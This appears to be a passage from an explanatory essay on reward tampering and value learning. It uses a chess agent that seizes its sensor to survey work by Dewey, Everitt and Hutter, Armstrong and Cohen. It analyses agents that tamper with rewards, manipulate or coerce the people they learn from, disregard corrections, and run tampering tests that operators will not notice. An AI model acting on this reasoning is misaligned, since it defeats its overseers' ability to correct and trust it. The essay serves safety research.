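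He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map his program found matches the ends to the ends and splits the middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.

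The same map gives a less obvious answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, its translated goal would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and 0.496 to the third. This is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the old goal shows it is right. Colthurst (2013) objected that a translated utility function would be a staircase, with sudden jumps between neighbouring states. A reply on the same page points out that φ gives probabilities, so the utility can change smoothly. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

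More recent work identifies concepts that carry over to a new model without guesswork. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, the two sets of observations are independent of each other.
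- Redundancy: each set alone is enough to determine the variable.

The other agent's hidden variable also has to account for everything the two sets have in common, so it must contain any variable that can be worked out from either set. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and apart from that, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of another. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep a goal about temperature in any new theory that makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they share. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

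The concept of who won a chess game can also meet the conditions. Suppose every game ends in checkmate and the referee reports only the winner. The final position and the report each determine who won, and once we know the winner, the report gives no further information about the position. But if the agent bribes the referee to record every game as a win, the report no longer determines the winner, and the guarantee fails. Input tampering can therefore remove the regularity that kept the concept stable. A concept designers care about, such as a person's welfare, may never have met the conditions even without tampering.

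### The experience machine

In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, a person faces the same choice. A machine can give the person any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or being loved. A person who plugs in for life forgets having done so. This matches the table column in which the chess agent seizes the sensor and forgets.

Philosophers use the machine to test theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes mental-state theories, according to which only how life feels from the inside matters in itself. The best-known example is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. By this standard, plugging in succeeds if experiences in the machine are better than those outside.

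Standard desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well if the person actually gets what they want. Someone who wants to win a real chess championship doesn't win one in the machine, however convincing the trophy looks, so plugging in is a failure. A subjective version of the theory requires only that people believe they are getting what they want, and by that standard plugging in is again a success. These three theories roughly match the three goals in the table, with pleasant experience in place of the sensor reading.

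A desire-satisfaction theory doesn't always count against the machine. It implies that plugging in improves the lives of the minority who want to do so. And if all of a person's desires concern their own mental states, it has the same implications as a mental-state theory. Whether plugging in is a failure therefore depends on what the person desires, just as whether seizing the sensor is a failure depends on what the agent's utility function scores.

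### Why people say no

Most people decline Nozick's offer. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 students preferred reality. Philosophers long took such answers as strong evidence that contact with reality matters in itself.

The answers may instead reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites studies in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent accepted a free swap.

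To test this explanation, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it for real life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison. When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent still did. If people cared mainly about reality, far more should have left for Monaco. But each group had only 24 students, and leaving the machine also meant losing every relationship they had known. De Brigard still favours a psychological explanation, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites aversion to risk as well as status quo bias.

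Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Of 77 students, 54.5 per cent said that Boris should choose the machine. But Boris had had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine, so anyone who valued both pleasure and reality could have given the same answer. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

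The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. Most said reality mattered in itself. His result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much, since even a tiny preference would decide between two equally happy lives.

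Relationships explain part of the resistance to entering an experience machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that 58 per cent of participants would stay out. When he added that all their family and friends had already entered machines, the figure fell to 32 per cent. Some people in earlier surveys had refused because they had responsibilities to others, even though the question was only about their own good. A person can therefore believe that the machine would give them a better life and still prefer to stay out.

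Together, the surveys suggest that many people have a mixed standard, and an agent could have one too. If the chess agent gives weight w to the sensor reading and 1 − w to real wins, then with the figures in the table, honest play scores 0.6 and seizing the sensor scores w + 0.5(1 − w), which is higher once w exceeds 0.2. A goal that is mostly about the world may therefore still favour tampering. An agent's refusal to tamper also doesn't prove that its goal is about the world, because the agent may be avoiding a risk or following a rule against changing anything.

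### An agent that wants to believe truly that it won

Some goals combine a state of mind with an outside fact. Weijers mentions a human example, Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which doesn't judge a life by mental states alone. Suppose the chess agent gets a utility of 1 if it won and believes it won, and 0 otherwise. This goal seems to rule out tampering, because a false belief that it won would give the agent a utility of 0.

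But a false belief also carries no penalty. Suppose the sensor fails to register one win in ten. An honest agent wins 60 per cent of its games but correctly believes it won in only 54 per cent. If it instead holds the sensor at 1, forgets having done so and plays as well as before, it will believe that it won every game. It will be right 60 per cent of the time, so tampering succeeds in raising its score from 0.54 to 0.6.

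The designers could subtract a penalty c each time the agent falsely believes it has won. Tampering would then be worth 0.6 − 0.4c, which is less than 0.54 if c is above 0.15. Rewarding only accurate beliefs would not work, since the agent could lose every game on purpose and be right about each loss.

A stricter goal would count a belief only if the agent would not have held it after a loss. With the sensor stuck at 1, the agent would believe it had won whatever happened on the board. None of its beliefs would count, even in the games it won, so tampering would score 0, compared with 0.54 for honest play.

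The agent can work this out only before it tampers. Once it has seized the sensor and forgotten doing so, it will think it is succeeding in every game. It has kept its original goal but is wrong about the facts, whereas the agent that replaced its utility function with "return 1" made no factual mistake when it rated its new prospects at the maximum. If someone showed the deluded agent the board and the stuck sensor, it would judge the tampering a failure by its own standard.

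## Agents that treat reward as evidence

So far, the chess agent has known its goal from the start, whether that was a sensor reading, a win or a belief. An agent could instead start out unsure which outcomes are valuable and use its rewards to find out. A reward of 1 after a win would then be evidence that winning is good. A sensor that always reads 1 provides no such evidence. Whether the agent would therefore see seizing the sensor as self-defeating depends on how it learns from its rewards.

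### Learning a utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that maximising expected reward doesn't match human goals, so extremely capable reinforcement learners would often work against what people want. Dewey's alternative is the value learner, an agent that learns and maximises a utility function it doesn't know at the start. Its designers have to specify what counts as evidence about that function.

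A value learner has a set of candidate utility functions. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(u | h) × u(h)]

The first sum runs over possible histories h, and the second over candidates u. P(u | h) is the probability the agent would give to candidate u after history h, so the agent judges each future by what it would know about its goal in that future.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the reason with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone it considers equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and the drone can find out where the person is for a penalty of 0.1. By the formula, finding out first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and guessing is worth 0.5. If the drone judged the delivery by its present, evenly split beliefs, either destination would score 0.5 whatever it had learned, so finding out would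 seem only to lower the score by 0.1.

The expression in square brackets gives each history a fixed number, so it is itself a utility function over histories, as the post points out. The agent therefore has one standard throughout, although its formula resembles the hedonistic agent's, which also judges the future by a later standard. Rewriting this agent's program with "return 1" wouldn't change its standard, unless the designers had said that such a rewrite counts as evidence.

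Suppose the chess agent is a value learner with two candidate utility functions. The first has probability 0.9 and assigns utility 1 to a won board and 0 to everything else. The second, with probability 0.1, assigns utility 1 only to a seized sensor and 0 otherwise. The agent can play, which leads to a won board with probability 0.6, or abandon the game and seize the sensor.

If the agent understands that a seized sensor reads 1 whichever candidate is right, the reading doesn't change its beliefs. Seizing the sensor is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while playing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Tampering therefore fails by the agent's own standard, but only because the agent knows which readings to disregard.

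### Taking every reward at face value

Everitt and Hutter studied a value learner whose evidence is the reward itself. They call the approach value reinforcement learning, and they consider the simplest case, where the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B describes what the agent expects to happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state.
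- C describes what the agent believes about utility. C(u) is the probability of candidate u, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all candidates that give state s a utility of r.

After observing reward r in state s, the agent discards every candidate that gives s a different utility. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. The result is C(u | s, r). The value of an action is

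V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u

This formula scores the state by its utility, and the reward appears only as evidence. But for any given s and r, every remaining candidate satisfies u(s) = r. Since their probabilities add up to 1, the sum over candidates is

Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r × Σ C(u | s, r) = r

Substituting this into the formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, summed over s and r

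An agent that takes every observed reward at face value ranks its actions by expected reward, exactly as a reward maximiser does, even though its designers built it to care about something else.

In the chess example, the agent expects a working sensor to report the true utility, so it gives a won board a 0.9 chance of producing a reward of 1. If it sees the 1, it keeps the first candidate. If it sees a 0, it keeps the second, which says the won board is worth nothing. A lost board always produces 0. Playing is therefore worth

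0.6 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54

Seizing the sensor guarantees a reward of 1. Only the second candidate utility function assigns a utility of 1 to a seized sensor, so the agent discards the first. The probability of the second candidate rises to 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so the agent values seizing the sensor at 1.

The starting probability of 0.1 cancels out. If the agent had given the second candidate a probability of one in a million, it would still value seizing the sensor at 1. It plans to become certain of a candidate it now considers very unlikely, because that candidate is an easy goal to satisfy.

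Everitt and Hutter's own example is more perverse. Their agent assigns probability 2/3 to a candidate that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 by the agent's current beliefs. But if the agent loses and also fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude that losing was always good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and carries it out.

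Other kinds of evidence have the same weakness. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers people's goals from what they do, and in apprenticeship learning it may ask them for advice. Everitt and Hutter argue that in the most straightforward versions of both, the agent may falsify what it sees or hears so that the evidence points to an easier goal.

### The consistency condition

The chess agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about the seized sensor. According to B, a reward of 1 is certain. According to C, the chance that a seized sensor has a utility of 1 is only 0.1. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to exclude tampering. They allow an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

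B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Playing passes this test. On a won board, both sets of beliefs give a 0.9 chance of 1 and a 0.1 chance of 0, and on a lost board both are certain of 0. Seizing the sensor fails, because 1 is not equal to 0.1. The agent then picks the allowed action with the highest V. The designers only need to be able to query the agent's beliefs. They don't need to list the forms tampering could take, or work out from the agent's internal representation whether its sensor is sound.

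Everitt and Hutter prove that this condition removes the observed reward from the agent's calculation. For an allowed action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s), so the agent's average belief in candidate u after seeing the reward is

Σ C(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u), summed over r

On average, the agent expects to end up with its present beliefs. The value of an allowed action is therefore

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u

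The agent now ranks its allowed actions by the states they lead to, using its present beliefs about what is valuable.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

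The designers could instead program the agent to maximise the last formula without a condition on its actions. But over many steps, an agent that never updated C(u) would learn nothing. An agent that did update C(u) would have its goal change slightly at each step, and Everitt and Hutter argue that it would resist learning, for the same reason that the realistic agent refuses "return 1".

The condition rules out seizing the sensor, but it doesn't lower the value the agent would place on seizing it. Seizing is still worth 1 under the original formula and playing is worth 0.54, so tampering would succeed if the agent were free to try it. Under the agent's present beliefs, however, seizing is worth only 0.1.

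The condition can also exclude tampering that is the better choice given the agent's current beliefs. If the second candidate has probability c, seizing has an expected value of c and playing has an expected value of 0.6 × (1 − c), so seizing is better when c exceeds 0.375. The condition still excludes seizing unless c is 1.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. The agent could move directly to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions from two states the researchers knew were free of tampering. It could choose only allowed actions, which under most settings led only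 to states with an accurate sensor. The researchers supplied the agents' beliefs about states and rewards, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that a system could learn suitable beliefs by itself.

Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point. The results cover only one action and one reward, and the condition is very strict. If the chess agent's B gave a won board a 0.89 chance of a reward of 1 while its C gave 0.9, the agent would not be allowed to play. A tiny chance that the sensor breaks during honest play could have the same effect. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate match, or a match on average across states, would be enough.

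The two sets of beliefs must also agree whenever the sensor is working, but it isn't clear how to guarantee this. Designers could derive C from B using states they know to be safe, as in the experiment. They could also start with C and specify how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings. If designers could do it, they could simply build an agent that maximises the undistorted reward.

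The condition permits some tampering. If every candidate gives a state a utility of 0, a sensor stuck at 0 doesn't change the predicted reward in that state. The agent gains nothing by breaking the sensor in this way, but might do so by accident. The condition also doesn't stop anyone else from tampering. Tampering might also serve the true goal, since a candidate that scores only the sensor reading fits every reward the agent could receive.

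### Steering the answer

A value learner can also manipulate the people it learns from. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) suggests that an agent could ask leading questions, wait until people are tired, or bribe or threaten them to get the answer it wants.

Such an agent might also avoid asking what is valuable. In an example named after Eddie Izzard's comedy sketch "Cake or Death", an agent considers it equally likely that cakes or deaths are valuable. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask which are valuable, and it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and values three deaths at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Like the drone, the agent judges each future by what it would believe then, but it can control what it will believe by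 choosing whether to ask.

Armstrong's first remedy, conservation of expected ethics, requires that no action change the average probability the agent expects to give a candidate later. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must then already believe that cakes are valuable. Everitt and Hutter's consistency condition guarantees a version of this principle.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the problem more generally. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h), after a complete history h. A process can have two desirable properties:

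- It is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows.
- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history is merely evidence about those facts. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where the sum runs over possible environments μ.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenced. In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child then gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

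If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is instead like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is influenceable.

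If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. The chess agent that takes every reward at face value can do the same. It expects to give the second candidate a probability of 0.1 on average if it plays, but 1 if it seizes the sensor.

A riggable process can make an agent give up reward to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. This is the worse action under both reward functions, since asking the father would have given a would-be banker 10 instead of 9 and a would-be doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, while any riggable process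 would lead to one if the reward functions were suitably relabelled.

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays White or Black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. If it wins 60 per cent of the games it tries to win and can lose nearly every game on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.6 to nearly 1.

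Armstrong's earlier paper proposed a stricter rule that would prevent this by requiring the average to stay the same given any fact about the world. If the coin is going to land on heads, for example, swapping changes the probability of the reward function for White from 1 to 0, so the rule forbids it. But Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that follows this rule, and was unsure whether the rule was too strict to be useful.

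Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. This is not very reassuring, because the same behaviour is optimal under both processes, so the chess agent would still swap. The counterpart may also contain strange goals. For example, in the coin-toss version of the career example, if both parents would say "banker", the child's goal becomes 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

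### Goals the agent can't change

Armstrong and colleagues use three instructions about an envelope to illustrate how to put a goal out of an agent's reach. If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only try to find out what that function is. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must maximise the function that someone would have written if they had never turned the agent on, writing in the envelope is again useless.

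Everitt and colleagues describe two designs based on similar ideas. One, the direct learning agent, treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and learns about it from information the user provides. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, if it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. It disregards sources it knows to be unreliable. Everitt and colleagues show that, under conditions similar to those for an agent that ignores changes to its reward function, the direct learning agent's only reason to influence the user's information is to make it more informative. Falsifying the information would be a failure, because the intended reward function would stay the same and the agent would know less about it.

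A counterfactual agent maximises the reward function that would have been installed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds. It gathers the diamond whatever signs are currently installed, so it gains nothing by stepping on the squares that reverse them.

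With one diamond and two rocks within reach, both designs earn the full intended reward of 1 per step. The agent that ignores changes earned this much only by chance. Direct learning and counterfactual agents plan for corrections in advance, so they may delay starting an unstoppable diamond-making process if the user might not want diamonds after all.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual agent in a small grid based on the career example. Money lies one square north of the starting point and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it gets and remains evenly split between the careers if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct because its safe policy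 is to walk to her. The table compares the best policies the agents learned.

| What the agents know at the start | Standard agent's plan | Score by its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
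| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same, unknown answer | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes four moves on a question whose answer it already knows, because it can't adopt the banker's goal until it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids the question for the same reason. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asks, it still values the money at half of 10. The agent estimates that this is its best result, but judged by the mother's answer, it earns nothing and is penalized for one move. The two agents behave alike only in the last case, where the standard process is already uninfluenceable. The comparison assumes that the mother is right, as the researchers stipulated.

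### When the agent disregards a real correction

How well direct learning works depends on the agent's assumptions about its evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't check how reliably the user's messages reflect it, and the designers have to specify this. They often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.

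A wrong assumption can lead the agent to disregard a genuine correction. Suppose the designers mistakenly build an agent that is 95 per cent sure the user wants rocks, and that expects the user's messages to be right 90 per cent of the time. The user then asks for diamonds. The agent's probability that the user wants diamonds rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

It therefore carries on gathering rocks. It judges that the user has probably made a mistake, and it has neither tampered with the message nor resisted it.

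Counterfactual agents don't need the designers to specify how reliable the user is. They can learn how the user makes corrections, as long as the user would behave the same way under the safe policy. But they may disregard a correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. For example, the user may notice a flaw in the reward function only because of something the agent did. If the agent had followed a safe policy of staying by the user's side, the user wouldn't have noticed the flaw, so the agent keeps following the flawed reward function.

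*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a simpler approach, in which the agent plans with a model that leaves out its own influence on what people teach it. The post tests designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains, and counts a design as unsafe if pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility. An agent planning with this model has no reason to press it, although the post describes planning with a deliberately inaccurate model as a kind of doublethink. It adds that value learners are computationally unrealistic, and that simple approximations can give them new reasons to modify themselves.

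Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. If the agent starts to disregard corrections, the user can replace the process with one that adopts the installed reward function. Armstrong and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even the career example requires precise definitions of "asking" and "parent".

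### Getting information by force

An agent that wants accurate evidence may still do harm to get it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The interrogation falsifies nothing and may tell the agent exactly what it needs to know.

Suppose the agent can wait five steps for the user to answer a polite question or force an answer in one step. If each step after it learns its goal is worth 1 point, using force gains 4 points. If the agent's candidate reward functions depend only on rocks and diamonds, none of them penalizes force, so it has no reason to wait. If it also assigned a probability of 0.3 to a reward function under which coercion loses 20 points, the expected loss would be 6 points and it would wait. Uncertainty about its goal therefore protects the user only if the agent assigns enough probability to reward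 functions that penalize the relevant harm.

Armstrong notes that an agent that meets the stricter rule wants to learn about values only to make better decisions. Once it is sure enough of its goal that no answer could change its plans, it has no reason to interrogate the user or even to ask politely.

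## Whether evidence can show an agent what reward stands for

A direct learning agent disregards false messages only because its designers have specified which sources to trust. Without such help, an agent that learned its goal from its rewards would have to work out what the rewards stand for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it can never be sure. If designers send a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and it would then regard tampering as doing its job. No observation can refute this conclusion.

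### Two models of the same rewards

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Cohen uses this imaginary box to show that the problem would remain even if designers could measure exactly what they wanted.

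The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- According to the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- According to the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Other proximal models could equate the reward with the number in a wire or a memory cell. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, all these models fit the data equally well.

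More data of the same kind don't help the agent learn what its reward stands for. Suppose the chess agent is 99 per cent confident in the model on which it gets a reward of 1 for winning, and 1 per cent confident in the model on which it gets a reward of 1 whenever its sensor reads 1. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 and, after each game, multiplies them by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reward it received. In honest games with a working sensor, that ratio is always 1, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after ten thousand games.

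Others had noticed the ambiguity before. *Environmental goals* describes an agent that gets its reward from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot on a plate. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is by showing it examples through a webcam. If the AI learns that a strawberry is a certain pattern of pixels, it may pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. (Yudkowsky calls the real strawberry the "proximal cause" of the image, so "proximal" has nearly the opposite meaning there.) Cohen and colleagues add that the agent has a reason to resolve the ambiguity and would do so by tampering.

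### The paper in front of the camera

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1 and discards the distal model.

The chess agent can run the equivalent test by holding the sensor at 1 during a lost game. Even if the distal model assigns a 1 per cent chance to a stray reward after a loss, one such test cuts that model's odds from 99:1 to about 1:1, and a second cuts them to about 1:100. No test of this kind can favour the distal model, because whenever the two numbers differ, the agent receives the one from the camera.

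This result depends on how the agent's program uses the number. Here, the agent counts whatever number arrives through the camera as reward, even when paper covers the lens. A direct learning agent treats the number as a report about something hidden, so it would conclude that the paper had made the report false, and its odds would not change. The claim that a test refutes the distal model is therefore stronger than the claim that no observation can refute the proximal one, because it requires an agent for which the number it receives is the quantity it has to maximise.

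Whether such an agent runs the test depends on what it could gain. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that an agent that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't test a hypothesis it considers a billion times less likely than the alternative. An agent with a long future ahead should run the test if the two hypotheses are comparably plausible and the test takes little effort.

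The chess agent can work out where the line falls. Suppose N games remain and it gives the proximal model probability p. Honest play earns an average of 0.6 per game on either model, for a total of 0.6N. To run the test, the agent gives up on winning one game and holds the sensor at 1. If the proximal model is right, it gets 1 for that game and can carry on tampering, for a total of N. If the distal model is right, it gets 0 for that game and goes back to honest play. The test is worthwhile if

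p × N + (1 − p) × 0.6(N − 1) > 0.6N

which simplifies to

p > 3 / (2N + 3)

With 5 games left, p has to exceed 23 per cent, but with 1,000 left it only has to exceed 0.15 per cent. An agent in this position tampers to find out whether tampering is a success by its own standard, and the attempt can be worthwhile even if it expects to fail.

### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the full argument:

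1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would let it take control of its reward for good, against human opposition.
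6. It can beat less capable opponents at a game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the agent will run the test and then pursue the signal. Assumptions 5 and 6 are needed only for the prediction that it will overpower people to protect that signal. If those two assumptions are false, the agent could still judge tampering a success, but it would lack the means to continue tampering.

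Cohen doesn't think assumption 2 is inevitable, and has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to avoid this. Most of the dispute is about assumptions 3 and 4, which depend on the agent's situation as well as its design.

Cohen defends assumption 4 by saying that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little reward. But the agent also risks losing future reward if it gets caught. Suppose there is a probability q that the operators will permanently switch off the chess agent if it runs its test. With many games left, the test is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 1.5q. If q is 1 per cent, p has to be above about 1.5 per cent even if millions of games remain, because a longer future increases what the agent can lose as well as what it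 can gain. A patient agent would therefore look for a test that nobody notices, or wait until nobody can stop it. Cohen also expects an agent to avoid tampering that would clearly get it shut down.

### What prior knowledge can do

Assumption 3 fails for some agents. Cohen's example is a program that can only choose moves in a simulated game of chess. The distal model, that winning brings reward, is simple. To state the proximal model, the program would have to represent a planet, a computer on it that simulates the game, and a physical process that the program might interfere with. It could also hardly test the proximal model by choosing chess moves. Cohen expects such an agent to take the distal model for granted.

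The chess agent with a referee and a sensor within reach, by contrast, already needs a model of the room to act in it, and adding the fact that its reward depends on the sensor makes that model only slightly more complex. The same applies to any agent whose work requires it to understand cameras, computers and people.

Under AIXI's rule for weighting hypotheses by length, a proximal model that is 20 bits longer than the distal one starts with about a millionth of the distal model's weight. By the formula above, a risk-free test would then be worthwhile only if the chess agent had at least about 1.6 million games left. If the proximal model were 200 bits longer, no realistic future would be long enough to justify the test.

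A system that has learned from a lot of human writing might find "do what the supervisor hopes for" a far more natural goal than "maximise this signal". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen replies that even if the intended goal were considerably more plausible, the agent would still try tampering just in case, provided that the test gives up little reward and the agent's horizon is long. The arithmetic works if the odds favouring the intended goal are 100 to 1, but not if they are 10^60 to 1. The argument doesn't establish which of these is closer to the truth for a trained system.

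Designers could try to shift the odds through training. An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggests covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that the rewards it gets during those times don't count. Cohen answers that this message also needs a channel, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which fits all the data again. The change makes the model slightly more complex, though, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such additions could make an agent stop considering it.

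*Environmental goals* raises the same difficulty for an alarm that reports interference with the reward, since a capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with the alarm too. It proposes a two-phase experiment in which researchers repeatedly give an agent new and easier ways to fake an apricot, first with the alarm on and later with it off. If the agent has learned to care about apricots, it will use its new abilities to supply real ones even without the alarm. But it may have learned only to avoid its own interference with the signal. To distinguish the two, Yudkowsky suggests observing what the agent does when somebody else starts to interfere.

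### Telling the agent what the reward means

People don't usually learn what others want from numbers alone. They can ask. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) builds a listener that treats what a person says as evidence about the person's reward function. It models the probability that the speaker chooses the words u as

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

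where θ is the speaker's reward function and M is the present situation. The first term covers words that the speaker chooses to get the right action now, such as "take the queen". The second covers words that describe what the speaker values in general. The number α sets the balance between them.

Language can be powerful evidence of this kind. If someone who cares about winning is 200 times as likely to say "only real wins count" as someone who cares about the sensor reading, hearing that sentence turns even odds into 200 to 1 odds that the speaker cares about winning. It doesn't strictly rule out the other possibility, because the speaker could be lying or confused. But an agent with a decent understanding of people would soon find it absurd that someone built a chess player because they enjoy seeing a 1 on a sensor.

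This answers the proximal model only if that model is a claim about what the designers wanted. It is such a claim in the summary of the argument by Cohen and colleagues, where the agent concludes that sending the reward was what satisfied people. In the interview, however, the models are about what determines the agent's reward. An agent can know what its designers meant and still have no reason to pursue it. The listener that hears "only real wins count" acts on it because its designers made the speaker's reward function its goal. A standard reinforcement learner would treat the sentence as useful information about how its designers are likely to behave.

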